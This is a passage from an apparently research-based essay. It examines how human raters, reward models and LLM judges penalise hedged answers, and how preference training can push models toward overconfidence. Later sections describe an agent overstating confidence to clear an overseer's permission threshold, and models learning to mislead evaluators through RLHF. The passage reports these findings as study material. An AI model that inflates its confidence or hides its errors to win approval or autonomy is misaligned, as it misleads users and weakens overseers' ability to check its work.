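|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on a strengthener | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's answers with a strengthener were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
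| Estimated chance that a person relies on a wrong answer, given a strengthener | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller and less accurate model from the same year, the estimated chance ranged from 25% in English to 55% in Japanese.

The last row is the product of the two rows above it, so it is accurate only if people are as likely to rely on wrong answers as on right ones. That was true in the experiment, where nobody saw the answers, but a real user might reject an implausible one. The row also covers only answers with a strengthener, and GPT-4o hedged 59% of its answers in Japanese, so the row doesn't show that Japanese speakers would rely on more wrong answers overall.

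However, the Japanese hedges protected people less than their frequency suggests. The same people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, apparently because hedges are so common in Japanese that they are a weaker sign of doubt. Users of a model that hedges everything may learn to ignore its hedges in the same way.

Rathi and colleagues also note that people tend to rely on plain answers even more than on answers with strengtheners, so a model can get people to rely on it more by leaving out expressions of uncertainty.

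None of this shows that people would choose a confident answer over a hedged one if they saw both. A user might be grateful for a hedge and look the answer up, which would be recorded in the experiment as not relying on the reply. Preference training uses raters' choices between answers, so evidence about reliance is only indirect evidence about its effects. Trust also doesn't always rise with confidence. According to Rathi and colleagues, Xu, Song and Lee (2025) found that people trusted language models more when the models expressed medium uncertainty.

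### When confidence goes unchecked

In their second study, Sah and colleagues varied how easily participants could find out whether the adviser was right. Some got free feedback, some got none, and some could buy feedback before each photograph for one lottery ticket. They could earn at most two tickets per photograph. The table shows how far participants moved toward the advice in each case.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Influence of confident advisers | Influence of unsure advisers |
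|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For one lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

When feedback was free, the difference in influence between confident and less confident advisers was small enough to be chance. Without feedback, confident advisers had much more influence, and participants rated them more credible (3.54 against 3.20). These participants couldn't tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, and gave both the same average accuracy rating. They were still somewhat wary of confident advisers, rating their credibility below the 4.41 that confident advisers got when participants knew they were right.

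When participants had to give up a ticket to get feedback, confidence increased an adviser's influence but had no significant effect on credibility ratings. Confident advisers can evidently sway people without being rated more credible, which is another reason not to treat reliance as a measure of preference.

Listeners also need repeated feedback to detect ordinary overconfidence. Sah and colleagues' inaccurate advisers were wrong every time, but an adviser who claims 95% confidence and is right 70% of the time is much harder to catch. Suppose a listener thinks that an adviser who claims 95% confidence is equally likely to be right 95% of the time or only 70%. One right answer raises the chance that the adviser is calibrated from 50% to 58%, while a wrong answer lowers it to 14%. The overconfident adviser has a 70% chance of getting the first answer right, and even over five checked answers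 has a 53% chance of making at most one mistake.

Listeners also can't tell from a single encounter whether an adviser's confidence varies. Palmeira and Heath found that advisers who made several predictions seemed more expert if their confidence varied more, even when their average confidence was lower. A rater who sees only one answer from a model can't tell whether the model sounds equally sure about everything.

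When people have to pay to check advice, an adviser's confidence can also discourage them from checking. Participants who could buy feedback did so only 22% of the time. Over the five photographs, those with an unsure adviser bought it 1.58 times on average, and those with a confident adviser 0.63 times. Among people who never bought feedback, confident advisers had about twice the influence of unsure ones (0.83 against 0.42). Among those who did buy it, confidence made no difference to influence, although buyers may have been more sceptical to begin with. If raters behave the same way, they will be least likely to check the wrong answers that sound most certain.

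## Whether raters and reward models penalise uncertainty

Confidence often persuaded people in the experiments on advice, but the participants weren't comparing AI answers for a developer. Some writers on AI assume that raters also favour confidence. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, states that raters penalise answers that admit uncertainty, and argues from this that preference training makes models indifferent to truth. The essay contains no measurements of raters' choices, and its examples show only how models answer. For instance, one model gave the current time in Tokyo without access to a clock, but it could have learned to do this from ordinary text without any rater preferring it.

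The claim that raters reward confidence can mean that they like strengtheners, which would lead to models that keep writing "I'm certain", or that they dislike hedges, which would lead to plain answers. A separate claim is that reward models magnify raters' preferences. If they do, nearly neutral raters could still produce a reward model that heavily penalises hedges, and developers would need to correct the reward model as well as instruct the raters.

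### Hedges in preference data

Zhou and colleagues found that in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, models without preference training used more hedges than strengtheners, while preference-trained models did the opposite. This difference led them to examine raters' choices in four sets of comparisons used to train an open-source reward model. The comparisons included answers based on web searches, summaries, and conversations with an assistant.

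| Texts containing | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts | Chance that such a text was the chosen one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% | 47% |
| A strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% | 48% |

The last column follows from the other two, because every comparison has one chosen and one rejected text. In these data, raters rejected texts with strengtheners slightly more often than they chose them. They also rejected texts with hedges more often than they chose them, by a slightly larger margin. Both differences were statistically significant.

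The gaps were wider when Zhou and colleagues compared the kinds of text directly. Raters chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with a strengthener. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with a strengthener. If these figures are percentage points, raters chose a hedged text over a plain one about 45 or 46 times in 100. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people are biased against uncertainty, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a preference this close to even. Hedges were also rare, so at most 9.5% of the comparisons can have had a hedge in only one text. The rest gave a reward model little direct evidence about hedging.

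### Whether the hedged answers were worse

A rater who cared only about correctness would still reject hedged answers more often if they were wrong more often. Suppose one answer is right with probability a and the other, independently, with probability b. The rater picks the right answer if only one is right, and otherwise tosses a coin. Then

P(first chosen) − P(second chosen) = a(1 − b) − b(1 − a) = a − b.

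A nine-point gap in accuracy would therefore be enough to produce a nine-point gap in raters' choices. In Zhou and colleagues' test on exam questions, hedged answers were 21 points less accurate than answers with a strengthener. Real raters miss many errors, and summaries differ from exam answers, so some dislike of hedges may well remain after allowing for quality. But the preference data could show the same counts even if raters had no such dislike.

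Newer research found a dislike of uncertainty among raters without looking for it. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, studied seven preference datasets with sparse autoencoders, networks that break the representation of a text into features people can describe in words. The features that predict which answer raters chose then describe what the raters seem to like. A workshop version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, applied the approach to six datasets. Five to ten concepts accounted for much of what could be predicted about raters' choices from the text, and the concepts it found included a dislike of uncertainty and of follow-up questions.

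This evidence makes it less likely that the pattern comes from Zhou and colleagues' choice of phrases or datasets. But it has the same weakness, because a feature can predict rejection without causing it. To separate tone from quality, an experimenter has to keep the answer the same and change only the wording. Gaertig and Simmons did this with human advisers and found that saying "I am not sure" lowered the advisers' ratings, but the advice was about sports results.

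### What users do with plain answers

Raters slightly prefer plain texts to texts with strengtheners, but readers treat plain answers as confident too. A reward that favours plain answers therefore still favours answers that people are likely to trust, so the raters' preference is not necessarily a preference for modesty.

Zhou and colleagues ran three more versions of their experiment with the obscure capitals to see whether people learn how far to trust an AI agent's wording. Each version had 25 new participants, who played 50 rounds with complete answers and learned after each round whether they had decided well. They earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. In one version, strengtheners always came with right answers and hedges with wrong ones. In the other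 two, the first 20 rounds included five exceptions to this pattern and the last 30 had none.

| The agent's wording in the first 20 rounds | Good decisions in those rounds | Good decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Five wrong answers with a strengthener | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers with a hedge | 66% | 98% |

With accurate wording throughout, participants made good decisions 97% of the time. Misplaced hedges did more damage at first than misplaced strengtheners, but participants recovered from them completely. Those who saw misplaced strengtheners had not fully recovered even after 30 accurate rounds. They also relied on hedged answers more often, 9% of the time compared with 3% in the original experiment, although every hedged answer they saw was wrong.

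The researchers removed the worst-performing fifth of participants to exclude inattentive people, so ordinary users may learn less well. Still, people can make good use of hedges that accompany wrong answers. If raters' choices remove those hedges from a model's answers, users lose useful information.

### Errors that raters miss in assertive answers

Confident wording can also raise scores from raters who have no particular preference for it, if it makes them overlook mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied crowdworkers who judged summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. One group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error.

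Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. DeVilling's claim that truth has no influence on the reward is therefore too strong, at least for these raters, though they gave truth little weight.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions about tone. In one, they told the models to be cautious and uncertain, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", and in another to be authoritative, assertive and persuasive. They also checked 300 texts themselves for each kind of error to estimate the true number of errors. The table leaves out refusals.

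| Hidden instruction | Texts in which crowdworkers saw a factual error | Texts in which the researchers saw one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most factual errors in the assertive texts, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. The crowdworkers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious texts but at less than a tenth of it in assertive ones. They had been instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they may have seen less need to check an assertive text, like the people who rarely paid to check a confident adviser.

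The exact rates are uncertain. The hidden instructions had five versions, including two about simple and complex language, so the researchers probably checked only about 60 texts for each. They also knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased.

A bigger problem is that the instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. One model normally gave a recipe when asked how to make sloe gin. Under the cautious instruction, it said it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make regular gin instead. A rater who marks that answer down is objecting to more than its tone. Across all the models, the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims that could be wrong.

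The study's correlation of 0.68 between how assertive a text seemed and its overall score has the same problem. Hosking and colleagues write that they cannot easily tell whether assertiveness makes texts seem better or good texts seem more assertive, though their conclusion says that annotators prefer assertive outputs. Good ratings also don't require an assertive tone. For the same quality score, answers from Cohere's commercial model Command 52B seemed less assertive than those from Llama 2 13B.

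The evidence about missed errors is stronger, because it compares two sets of judgments about texts written under the same instruction. It also suggests a different remedy, since telling raters not to penalise hedges would do little about errors they miss.

### The same answer with and without a hedge

It is easier to hold an answer fixed when testing a reward model, which can score any number of versions of the same sentence. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". Their questions came from four sets that covered mathematics, exam subjects and general reasoning. They argued that a reward model capable of answering the questions should rank the four possible answers like this:

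right and plain ≥ right and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and plain.

They tested five reward models. DeBERTa is the older model that Zhou and colleagues had also tested. The other four, including three from the Skywork family, were at or near the top of a public ranking of reward models. The table shows how often each model scored a wrong answer higher with a hedge than without one. It also shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when only the right answer contained a hedge.

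| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer scored higher (exam questions) | Accuracy lost when the right answer was hedged (all questions) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 38% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 3% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 28% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2% | 27.1 points |

The average loss was 22.6 points. For Skywork-Llama-8B, a hedged right answer outscored a plain wrong one only 46% of the time on the exam questions and 27% on the mathematics questions. A model trained with such a reward would often score higher for stating a wrong answer plainly than for hedging the right one. DeBERTa lost the least, but its accuracy was already low. In a separate test on mathematics problems, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones of ordinary length no better than chance.

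The penalty also barely depended on whether doubt was justified. The four newer reward models scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged version at least 96% of the time on exam questions they ranked correctly, and 82% to 99% of the time on questions they got wrong.

The one exception to the preference for plain wrong answers was AllenAI-Llama-8B, which scored the hedged version higher 63% of the time on a set of questions with especially plausible wrong options. The experiment used only one hedge, which made the answer seven words longer. Some of the loss could come from this extra length, because the newer reward models penalised long answers in another of Fein and colleagues' tests. But that test added about 300 words, and seven extra words are unlikely to explain losses of over 20 points. Replacing the hedge with a neutral phrase of the same length would show how much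 of the loss comes from length.

### Removing one direction inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues could remove most of the penalty without retraining the reward models. Just before a reward model produces its score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists over hedged answers and again over plain ones, took the difference, and scaled it to length 1. This gave them a direction p that separates the two kinds of wording. They then replaced h with

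h − (p · h) p,

where p · h measures how far h extends in the direction p. The operation resembles deleting the north–south coordinate of a place on a map while keeping its east–west coordinate. The reward model then calculates its score from what is left.

After the correction, the average effect of a hedge on accuracy was close to zero for every reward model, ranging from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6. On the exam questions, Skywork-Qwen-8B scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the plain version 70% of the time, up from 6%. The scores also began to depend on whether the reward models could distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The four newer models scored the plain version of a right answer above the hedged version on 63% to 75% of the exam questions they ranked correctly, but on only 34% to 50% of those they ranked incorrectly.

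Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broader test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. But the corrected scores still often conflicted with Fein and colleagues' own ranking. After the correction, a newer reward model scored the hedged version of the right answer above the plain one on a quarter to over a third of the exam questions it could answer. Training on those scores could teach a model to express unwarranted doubt.

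Stated confidence was harder to correct. Fein and colleagues adapted a test by Leng and colleagues. They added a "low", "medium" or "high" confidence label to correct answers, and measured how well the highest-scoring label correlated with the reward model's ability to answer the question. Removing the directions associated with the labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Those directions apparently contained information about when high confidence was justified in the second model. Removing only half of the component along each direction avoided the damage.

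### Whether reward models magnify the preference

Zhou and colleagues' scores suggest that a reward model greatly magnified raters' preference for plain replies over hedged ones. They tested the reward model, DeBERTa, with questions about capital cities and replies such as "I think it's". Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, replies with strengtheners 0.82 and hedged replies −1.86. Under the choice formula used to train reward models, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged replies implies that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. In the preference data, they had chosen plain texts over hedged ones perhaps 55% of the time.

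But the two numbers come from very different texts. A hedge is a small part of a summary or a conversation, but it made up most of each reply about capitals. When Fein and colleagues tested the same reward model on complete answers, the effect was much milder. The plain version of a wrong answer scored higher than the hedged version in 61% to 73% of cases, depending on the questions. If hedges always lowered the score by nearly six points, that figure would be close to 100%.

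Even if a reward model scored the plain answer higher 100% of the time, that wouldn't prove it had magnified raters' preference. Suppose raters choose plain answers over otherwise identical hedged ones 52% of the time, and the reward model learns this perfectly. It will score every plain answer higher by log(0.52/0.48), or 0.08, so the plain answer will always win by a tiny margin. To detect magnification, researchers have to compare the size of the margin with how often raters choose the plain answer.

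The accuracy losses are better evidence because they come from comparing hedged right answers with plain wrong ones, where correctness ought to matter more than the hedge. A margin of 0.08 should rarely outweigh correctness unless the reward model scores right and wrong answers almost the same, but in the newer reward models a hedge often did outweigh it. The same test with people is missing. If raters without an answer key also preferred plain wrong answers to hedged right ones, the reward models would be reproducing the raters' preference accurately. The raters' small preference in the four datasets that Zhou and colleagues searched can't serve as the baseline, because the newer reward models were trained on different data.

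Training can enlarge raters' preference even when the reward model matches it exactly, as in the Luganville example. If raters there chose the plain answer only 54.5% of the time, a model trained with β = 0.1 would still give it 86% of the time.

### Language models as judges

Developers and researchers also ask language models to grade answers, since this costs less than hiring people. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five such judges, all from earlier generations of models. For one part, GPT-4o added hedges or expressions of certainty to some answers without changing their content, and people checked the results. Each judge then chose which of two answers followed an instruction correctly. The table shows how often each judge chose correctly.

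| Judge | Both answers plain | Only the right answer hedged | Only the wrong answer hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77% | 47% | 94% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77% | 58% | 90% |
| Llama 3 70B | 89% | 72% | 96% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93% | 86% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 88% | 96% |

Stronger judges were less sensitive to hedges. As in DeBERTa's scores, plain answers did best, followed by those with strengtheners and then those with hedges.

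In the other part, judges marked single answers as correct or incorrect against a reference answer. GPT-4o accepted 93% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were stated plainly but only 74% when they were hedged. GPT-4 Turbo was an exception and accepted slightly more hedged answers than plain ones. Some of the rejections may be defensible, because some hedges nearly withdrew the answer. One began "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then gave a name.

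People did not share this bias when they did the same job. Nine annotators, three for each kind of wording, marked 100 answers using the reference answers. Their accuracy was 87.3% for both plain answers and those with strengtheners, and 87.0% for those with hedges. The test was small, and the annotators only had to check whether each answer matched the reference answer, whereas raters usually have to decide which of two answers is better, often without a reference answer. People can evidently ignore a hedge when they know the right answer, but the wording may still sway them when they don't.

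The judges' bias was large enough to reverse a comparison between models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time when neither model's answers contained hedges. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, it won 22.8% of the time. A developer who used this judge to produce preference data would train a model to avoid hedges, even if no human rater had objected to them.

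Better instructions to the judge may help. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which describes a method for generating preference data, includes a prompt that asks the judge whether an answer's confidence fits its correctness. The prompt treats an answer that expresses no uncertainty as confident. It puts correct, confident answers in the same category as answers that contain mistakes but mark precisely where they may be wrong. But a judge can apply this standard only if it can tell which answers are correct. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* also tested several ways of prompting judges, and some reduced the bias but none removed it.

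## What a reward for confidence does to a model's answers

Several reward models score an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged right one. Depending on what else the reward contains, training with this bias might lead a model to exaggerate its confidence a little or to sound certain about everything. The economists' models can help predict which will happen, but only where a rater resembles the audiences in those models.

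### How a rater differs from the economists' audiences

A rater usually sees two answers to a question, picks one without knowing the right answer, and moves on to the next pair. Neither answer comes with a record of earlier mistakes. None of the economists' audiences is in quite this position, so only some of the economists' predictions apply to raters.

| What the economists assume | The rater's position | What carries over |
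|---|---|---|
| The audience sees the outcome and compares it with the forecaster's signal (Ottaviani and Sørensen) | The rater often never learns the right answer | Not the argument for shading, though expected answers may still have an advantage |
| The closest of many forecasts wins, and winners share the prize (Ottaviani and Sørensen) | Two answers compete, usually with no outcome to decide between them | Not the reason for leaving the crowd |
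| The market judges decisions before it knows whether they were right (Prendergast and Stole) | The rater judges at once and keeps no record | Early exaggeration, but not later stubbornness |
| The audience can't check whether a question was answerable (Backus and Little) | The same, even for most raters with an answer key | Guessing instead of "I don't know" |
| Some listeners believe whatever they hear (Kartik and colleagues) | The rater may take the wording at face value | Inflated claims |

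The argument for shading no longer applies when the rater never looks up the answer, but such a rater may still favour conventional content. If the rater also likes unhedged wording, training will favour conventional answers stated with certainty, so a model can be cautious about content while exaggerating its confidence.

Comparing two answers produces a winner, as a forecasting contest does, but a rater without an answer key doesn't choose the winner by accuracy. An answer therefore gains nothing from being right when few competing answers are. A reward model trained on the raters' choices also scores each answer separately, regardless of the answer it was compared with.

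Sah and colleagues' participants found confident advisers less credible after seeing them fail. A rater who doesn't know which model wrote an answer can't judge it by that model's past mistakes, so this check on overconfidence is missing.

The reward model also doesn't learn to discount exaggeration during training, as listeners in the economists' models do. Its scores normally stay fixed while developers use it, so if "I'm certain" adds half a point at the start, it still adds half a point when every answer contains it. In this respect the reward model resembles the naive listeners of Kartik and colleagues. Their analyst, however, stops inflating once the average response is high enough, whereas a reward that keeps rising with confidence favors answers at the top of the scale. Developers can update the reward model only by collecting new comparisons and retraining it.

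None of this requires the model to want approval, because training makes higher-scoring wording more likely whether or not the model has any motive.

### How far a bonus pushes stated confidence

A simple illustration shows why it matters whether anything in the reward opposes exaggeration. Suppose that an answer is right with probability p and that the model states a confidence of r. The reward includes a bonus b·r for stated confidence and a penalty for the distance between r and p:

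reward = b·r − w(r − p)².

The numbers b and w set the strength of the bonus and the penalty. (The penalty is what the Brier score costs a dishonest forecaster on average.) Raising r slightly changes the reward at the rate b − 2w(r − p), which reaches zero at

best r = p + b/2w, capped at 1.

With b = 0.2 and w = 1, the model should add 10 percentage points to its honest probability and state 70% for an answer that has a 60% chance of being right. With a weaker penalty of w = 0.25, it should add 40 points and state 100% for every answer that has at least a 60% chance of being right.

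If w = 0, even a tiny bonus makes full confidence (a report of 1) the best report for every answer, including those that are almost certainly wrong.

Preference training is closer to this last case. Lovén and colleagues point out that its usual forms contain no term that penalises a gap between stated confidence and the truth. The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits the change, so if that model is well calibrated, a strong enough penalty keeps the trained model close to calibrated. But this protection weakens if developers train in several rounds, starting each from the result of the last.

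In the Luganville example, one round of training with β = 1 raised the share of plain answers from 50% to 60%. If each new round starts from the previous round's model and uses the same reward model, the second round raises the share to 69% and the fifth to 88%, the same share that a single round with β = 0.2 would give.

### When raters catch some of the errors

Raters do notice some mistakes, and a confident mistake may cost more than a hedged one. Suppose now that the model can only choose between confident and hedged wording. Confident wording earns a bonus b. If the answer is wrong, the rater catches the error with probability q, and the confident answer then loses L more than a hedged one would. Confident wording pays on average when

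b > (1 − p) · q · L, or p > 1 − b/(qL).

With b = 0.2 and L = 1, if the rater catches every error, confident wording is worthwhile only for answers with more than an 80% chance of being right. If the rater catches 30% of errors, the threshold falls to 33%, so confident wording is worthwhile even for many answers that are probably wrong.

Suppose the model's answers are spread evenly over all chances of being right, from 0 to 100%.

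| Share of errors the rater catches | Confident wording pays above | Share of answers worded confidently | Share of those that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| 30% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| 20% or less | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Confident wording becomes less informative as raters catch fewer errors, and at a catch rate of 20% it gives readers no information. A rate that low is plausible, since crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment reported factual errors in assertive texts less than a tenth as often as the researchers did.

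A harsher penalty can make up for poor checking. At a catch rate of 30%, raising the penalty L from 1 to 3.3 would bring the threshold back to 80%. But developers can't set L directly in preference training, because L depends on how heavily raters mark down an answer when they see that it is wrong.

The threshold also assumes that the model can vary its wording with its chance of being right. If it can't, it has to word every answer the same way, and only its average accuracy matters. A model that is right 60% of the time should then hedge every answer if raters catch all its errors, and none if they catch only 30% of them. The experts in economists' theories need self-knowledge to exaggerate in order to look able, but for a model rewarded for confident wording, self-knowledge mainly allows selective hedging.

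### When confidence wins permission to act

Lovén and colleagues prove a result about an AI agent that states its confidence before acting. The agent earns a Brier score for its stated confidence and an extra reward if it gets permission to act without supervision, which depends on the confidence it states. If the chance of permission rises gradually with stated confidence, the agent exaggerates by a small amount given by the same formula, b/2w. Here b is the value of permission multiplied by how fast the chance of getting it rises.

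If the overseer instead grants permission at a fixed threshold t, the agent exaggerates whenever

v > (t − p)²,

where v is the value of permission relative to the weight on the Brier score. With t = 0.7 and v = 0.04, an agent with any honest probability between 50% and 70% does best to state exactly 70%. An overseer who understands this can set the threshold at 90%, and then only agents with at least a 70% chance of success will claim enough confidence to pass. But with v = 0.16 the threshold would have to be 110%, so no threshold could keep out all the agents below 70%.

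This exaggeration is also slow to detect. By their formula, about 600 checked answers are enough to detect an exaggeration of 10 percentage points, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and at most a 5% chance of missing a real one. An exaggeration half as large requires four times as many answers.

A test of the theory used Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, to generate 32 answers to each of 100 questions on arithmetic, facts and programming, and repeated this with five random seeds. A selection rule then picked one answer per question, using a score that compared each answer's confidence with whether the answer was right and added a bonus if the confidence passed a threshold.

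Without the bonus, selection improved calibration, reducing the average squared gap between confidence and correctness from 0.55 for a single unselected answer to 0.27. With a bonus weighted four times as heavily as the accuracy score, the gap was 0.39. With a threshold of 0.7, about 66% of the selected answers to hard questions had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% without selection. The researchers found the same overall pattern in two other small models.

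These results confirm that the rule selects what the theory predicts, but the researchers wrote the bonus into the rule, so the experiment can't show that raters give one. They also selected among finished answers instead of training a model. They measured confidence by averaging the model's token probabilities because stated confidence had been useless in an earlier run, where 93% of the selected answers claimed 100% confidence and the rest claimed 95%.

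The selection rule used information that most raters lack, namely which answers were right. In a control experiment, the researchers used a rule without that information that favoured confidence close to 0 or 1. It picked answers with an average confidence of 0.96, and the squared gap rose to 0.60, slightly worse than with no selection.

### How reward models score a confidence number

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They tested reward models and then used them in training. They took nearly 3,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test of reward models in which one answer in each pair counts as better. They put a prompt before each question asking for an answer followed by a confidence score out of 10, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of each answer. The number was random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence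 or from 0 to 3 for low.

The table shows the results for ArmoRM, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B, with that prompt and without it.

| Share of cases, leaving out ties | With the prompt | Without the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer scored higher with high confidence than with low | 97% | 61% |
| Worse answer scored higher with high confidence than with low | 87% | 53% |
| Worse answer with high confidence outscored better answer with low confidence | 59% | 11% |

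A reward model should score a good answer higher when it comes with high confidence, so the 97% is fine. The problem is that the same confidence number also raised the scores of 87% of the worse answers. Without confidence numbers, ArmoRM scored the worse answer higher in only 8% of pairs.

Leng and colleagues tested 15 reward models, including some trained by direct preference optimisation. With the prompt asking for a confidence number, all 15 usually scored the same answer higher with high confidence than with low, whether it was the better or the worse answer of its pair. Ten of them usually scored a worse answer with high confidence above a better one with low confidence. Without the prompt, none of the 15 usually did this, and two usually scored the worse answers higher with low confidence. The bias is therefore stronger when the prompt asks for a confidence number, which few ordinary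 user requests do.

They also compared two publicly available models, Llama 3 8B and Tulu 2 7B, before and after preference training by other developers. Each model answered questions from six test sets and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread over more of the scale before preference training and were concentrated near the top afterwards.

A bonus for stated confidence would produce this change, but higher confidence doesn't always worsen calibration. In a separate training run by Leng and colleagues, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K rose from 55% to 74% when it wrote out its reasoning, and its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. These figures imply that the model stated almost 100% confidence both before and after training, and that its calibration improved because more of its answers were correct.

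### Training with a corrected reward

Leng and colleagues then changed the reward and retrained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In their first method, they corrected the reward model by making two copies of each answer in a set of comparisons, one with high confidence and one with low. They trained the reward model to score the high-confidence copy higher if raters had chosen the answer, and the low-confidence copy higher if raters had rejected it. For Llama's reward model, the share of worse answers that scored higher with high confidence than with low dropped from 94% to 38%.

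The second method leaves the reward model alone and corrects its scores. The developer removes the confidence number from an answer, gets a score R for what remains, and compares it with a running average A of earlier scores. If s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, then

adjusted reward = R + 2 · (R − A) · (s − 0.5).

An answer that scores one point above average gains a point if it expresses full confidence and loses one if it expresses none. The effects are reversed for an answer one point below average.

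This isn't a proper scoring rule, because the adjustment is linear in s. The reward is therefore highest when s is 0 or 1, even if an answer has a 60% chance of being good. Both methods also treat raters' preferences as a measure of correctness, so they can teach a model to be confident about answers that raters like. This improves calibration only to the extent that raters like correct answers.

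The researchers measured calibration on six question sets and had each model answer both directly and with written reasoning. The table gives averages over the 12 combinations, along with scores on MT-Bench, a 10-point test of answer quality in conversations.

| Preference training | Llama: calibration error | Llama: AUROC | Llama: quality | Mistral: calibration error | Mistral: AUROC | Mistral: quality |
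|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.387 | 0.560 | 7.34 | 0.369 | 0.560 | 7.65 |
| Ordinary | 0.355 | 0.562 | 8.00 | 0.369 | 0.548 | 7.84 |
| Ordinary reward model, some prompts ask for confidence | 0.403 | 0.522 | 7.81 | 0.373 | 0.545 | 7.83 |
| Corrected reward model, same prompts | 0.315 | 0.564 | 8.05 | 0.299 | 0.559 | 7.95 |
| Corrected scores, some prompts ask for confidence | 0.271 | 0.558 | 7.87 | 0.324 | 0.568 | 7.92 |

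The way a reward model scores stated confidence affects how much confidence the trained model states. The best causal evidence comes from comparing training with the ordinary and corrected reward models, using the same prompts, starting model and training method. Calibration error was lower with the corrected reward model in all 24 combinations of language model, question set and way of answering.

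The ordinary reward model had its clearest effect on Llama. When some training prompts asked for a confidence number that the reward model could score, calibration error rose in 9 of 12 combinations compared with ordinary training. In three of them, Llama appears from the figures to have claimed full confidence for every answer, which is the best report in the illustration when nothing opposes the bonus. Part of the change may have come from less varied training data, because one prompt was repeated thousands of times. The same prompts made little difference for Mistral.

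The evidence that ordinary preference training damages calibration is weaker. Leng and colleagues write that it does, but in their figures, Llama's calibration error fell after ordinary training in 9 of 12 combinations. Mistral's error rose in 8 of 12, mostly by very small amounts, and its average didn't change. Ordinary training in this experiment didn't include requests for confidence numbers, so the reward model couldn't directly reward them.

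The success of the corrections also doesn't show that a biased reward caused the miscalibration, because the corrected reward models did more than remove a bias. They actively rewarded low confidence in answers like those that raters had rejected, and both language models ended up with a lower calibration error than before any preference training.

The corrections mostly lowered stated confidence and did little to help the models distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Average AUROC, which measures that ability, stayed within a percentage point of its value before training. In the clearest case, Mistral trained with the corrected reward model reached a calibration error of 0.01 when answering SciQ's science questions directly. Its AUROC was 0.51 and its accuracy was 89%, so it would have done about as well by stating 89% confidence for every answer.

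Both corrections improved calibration with little or no loss in answer quality. On MT-Bench, models trained with either correction scored close to those with ordinary training. On Arena-Hard, a harder test of technical requests, Llama scored 14.1 and 13.7 with the two corrections, against 14.6 with ordinary training. The weight of 2 in the second method is a compromise, because smaller weights gave Llama slightly better answer quality but worse calibration.

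A version for direct preference optimisation also improved discrimination. Leng and colleagues continued training a Mistral model on the comparisons with high- and low-confidence copies, and its average calibration error fell from 0.362 to 0.224 while its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.63. Training on the same comparisons without confidence numbers lowered the error to 0.283, so more than half of the improvement in calibration came from further preference training that didn't reward stated confidence.

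### Training that wins approval without accuracy

A model can also gain approval by making its errors harder to find. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in ordinary preference training, without instructing the models to mislead anyone. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the form of preference training that uses a reward model.)

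In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it in two runs. One used a reward model built from choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. The other used a reward model that imitated people's judgments of similar arguments. In a second task, the model wrote programs, and its reward depended on whether they passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward stood in for human raters, who in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

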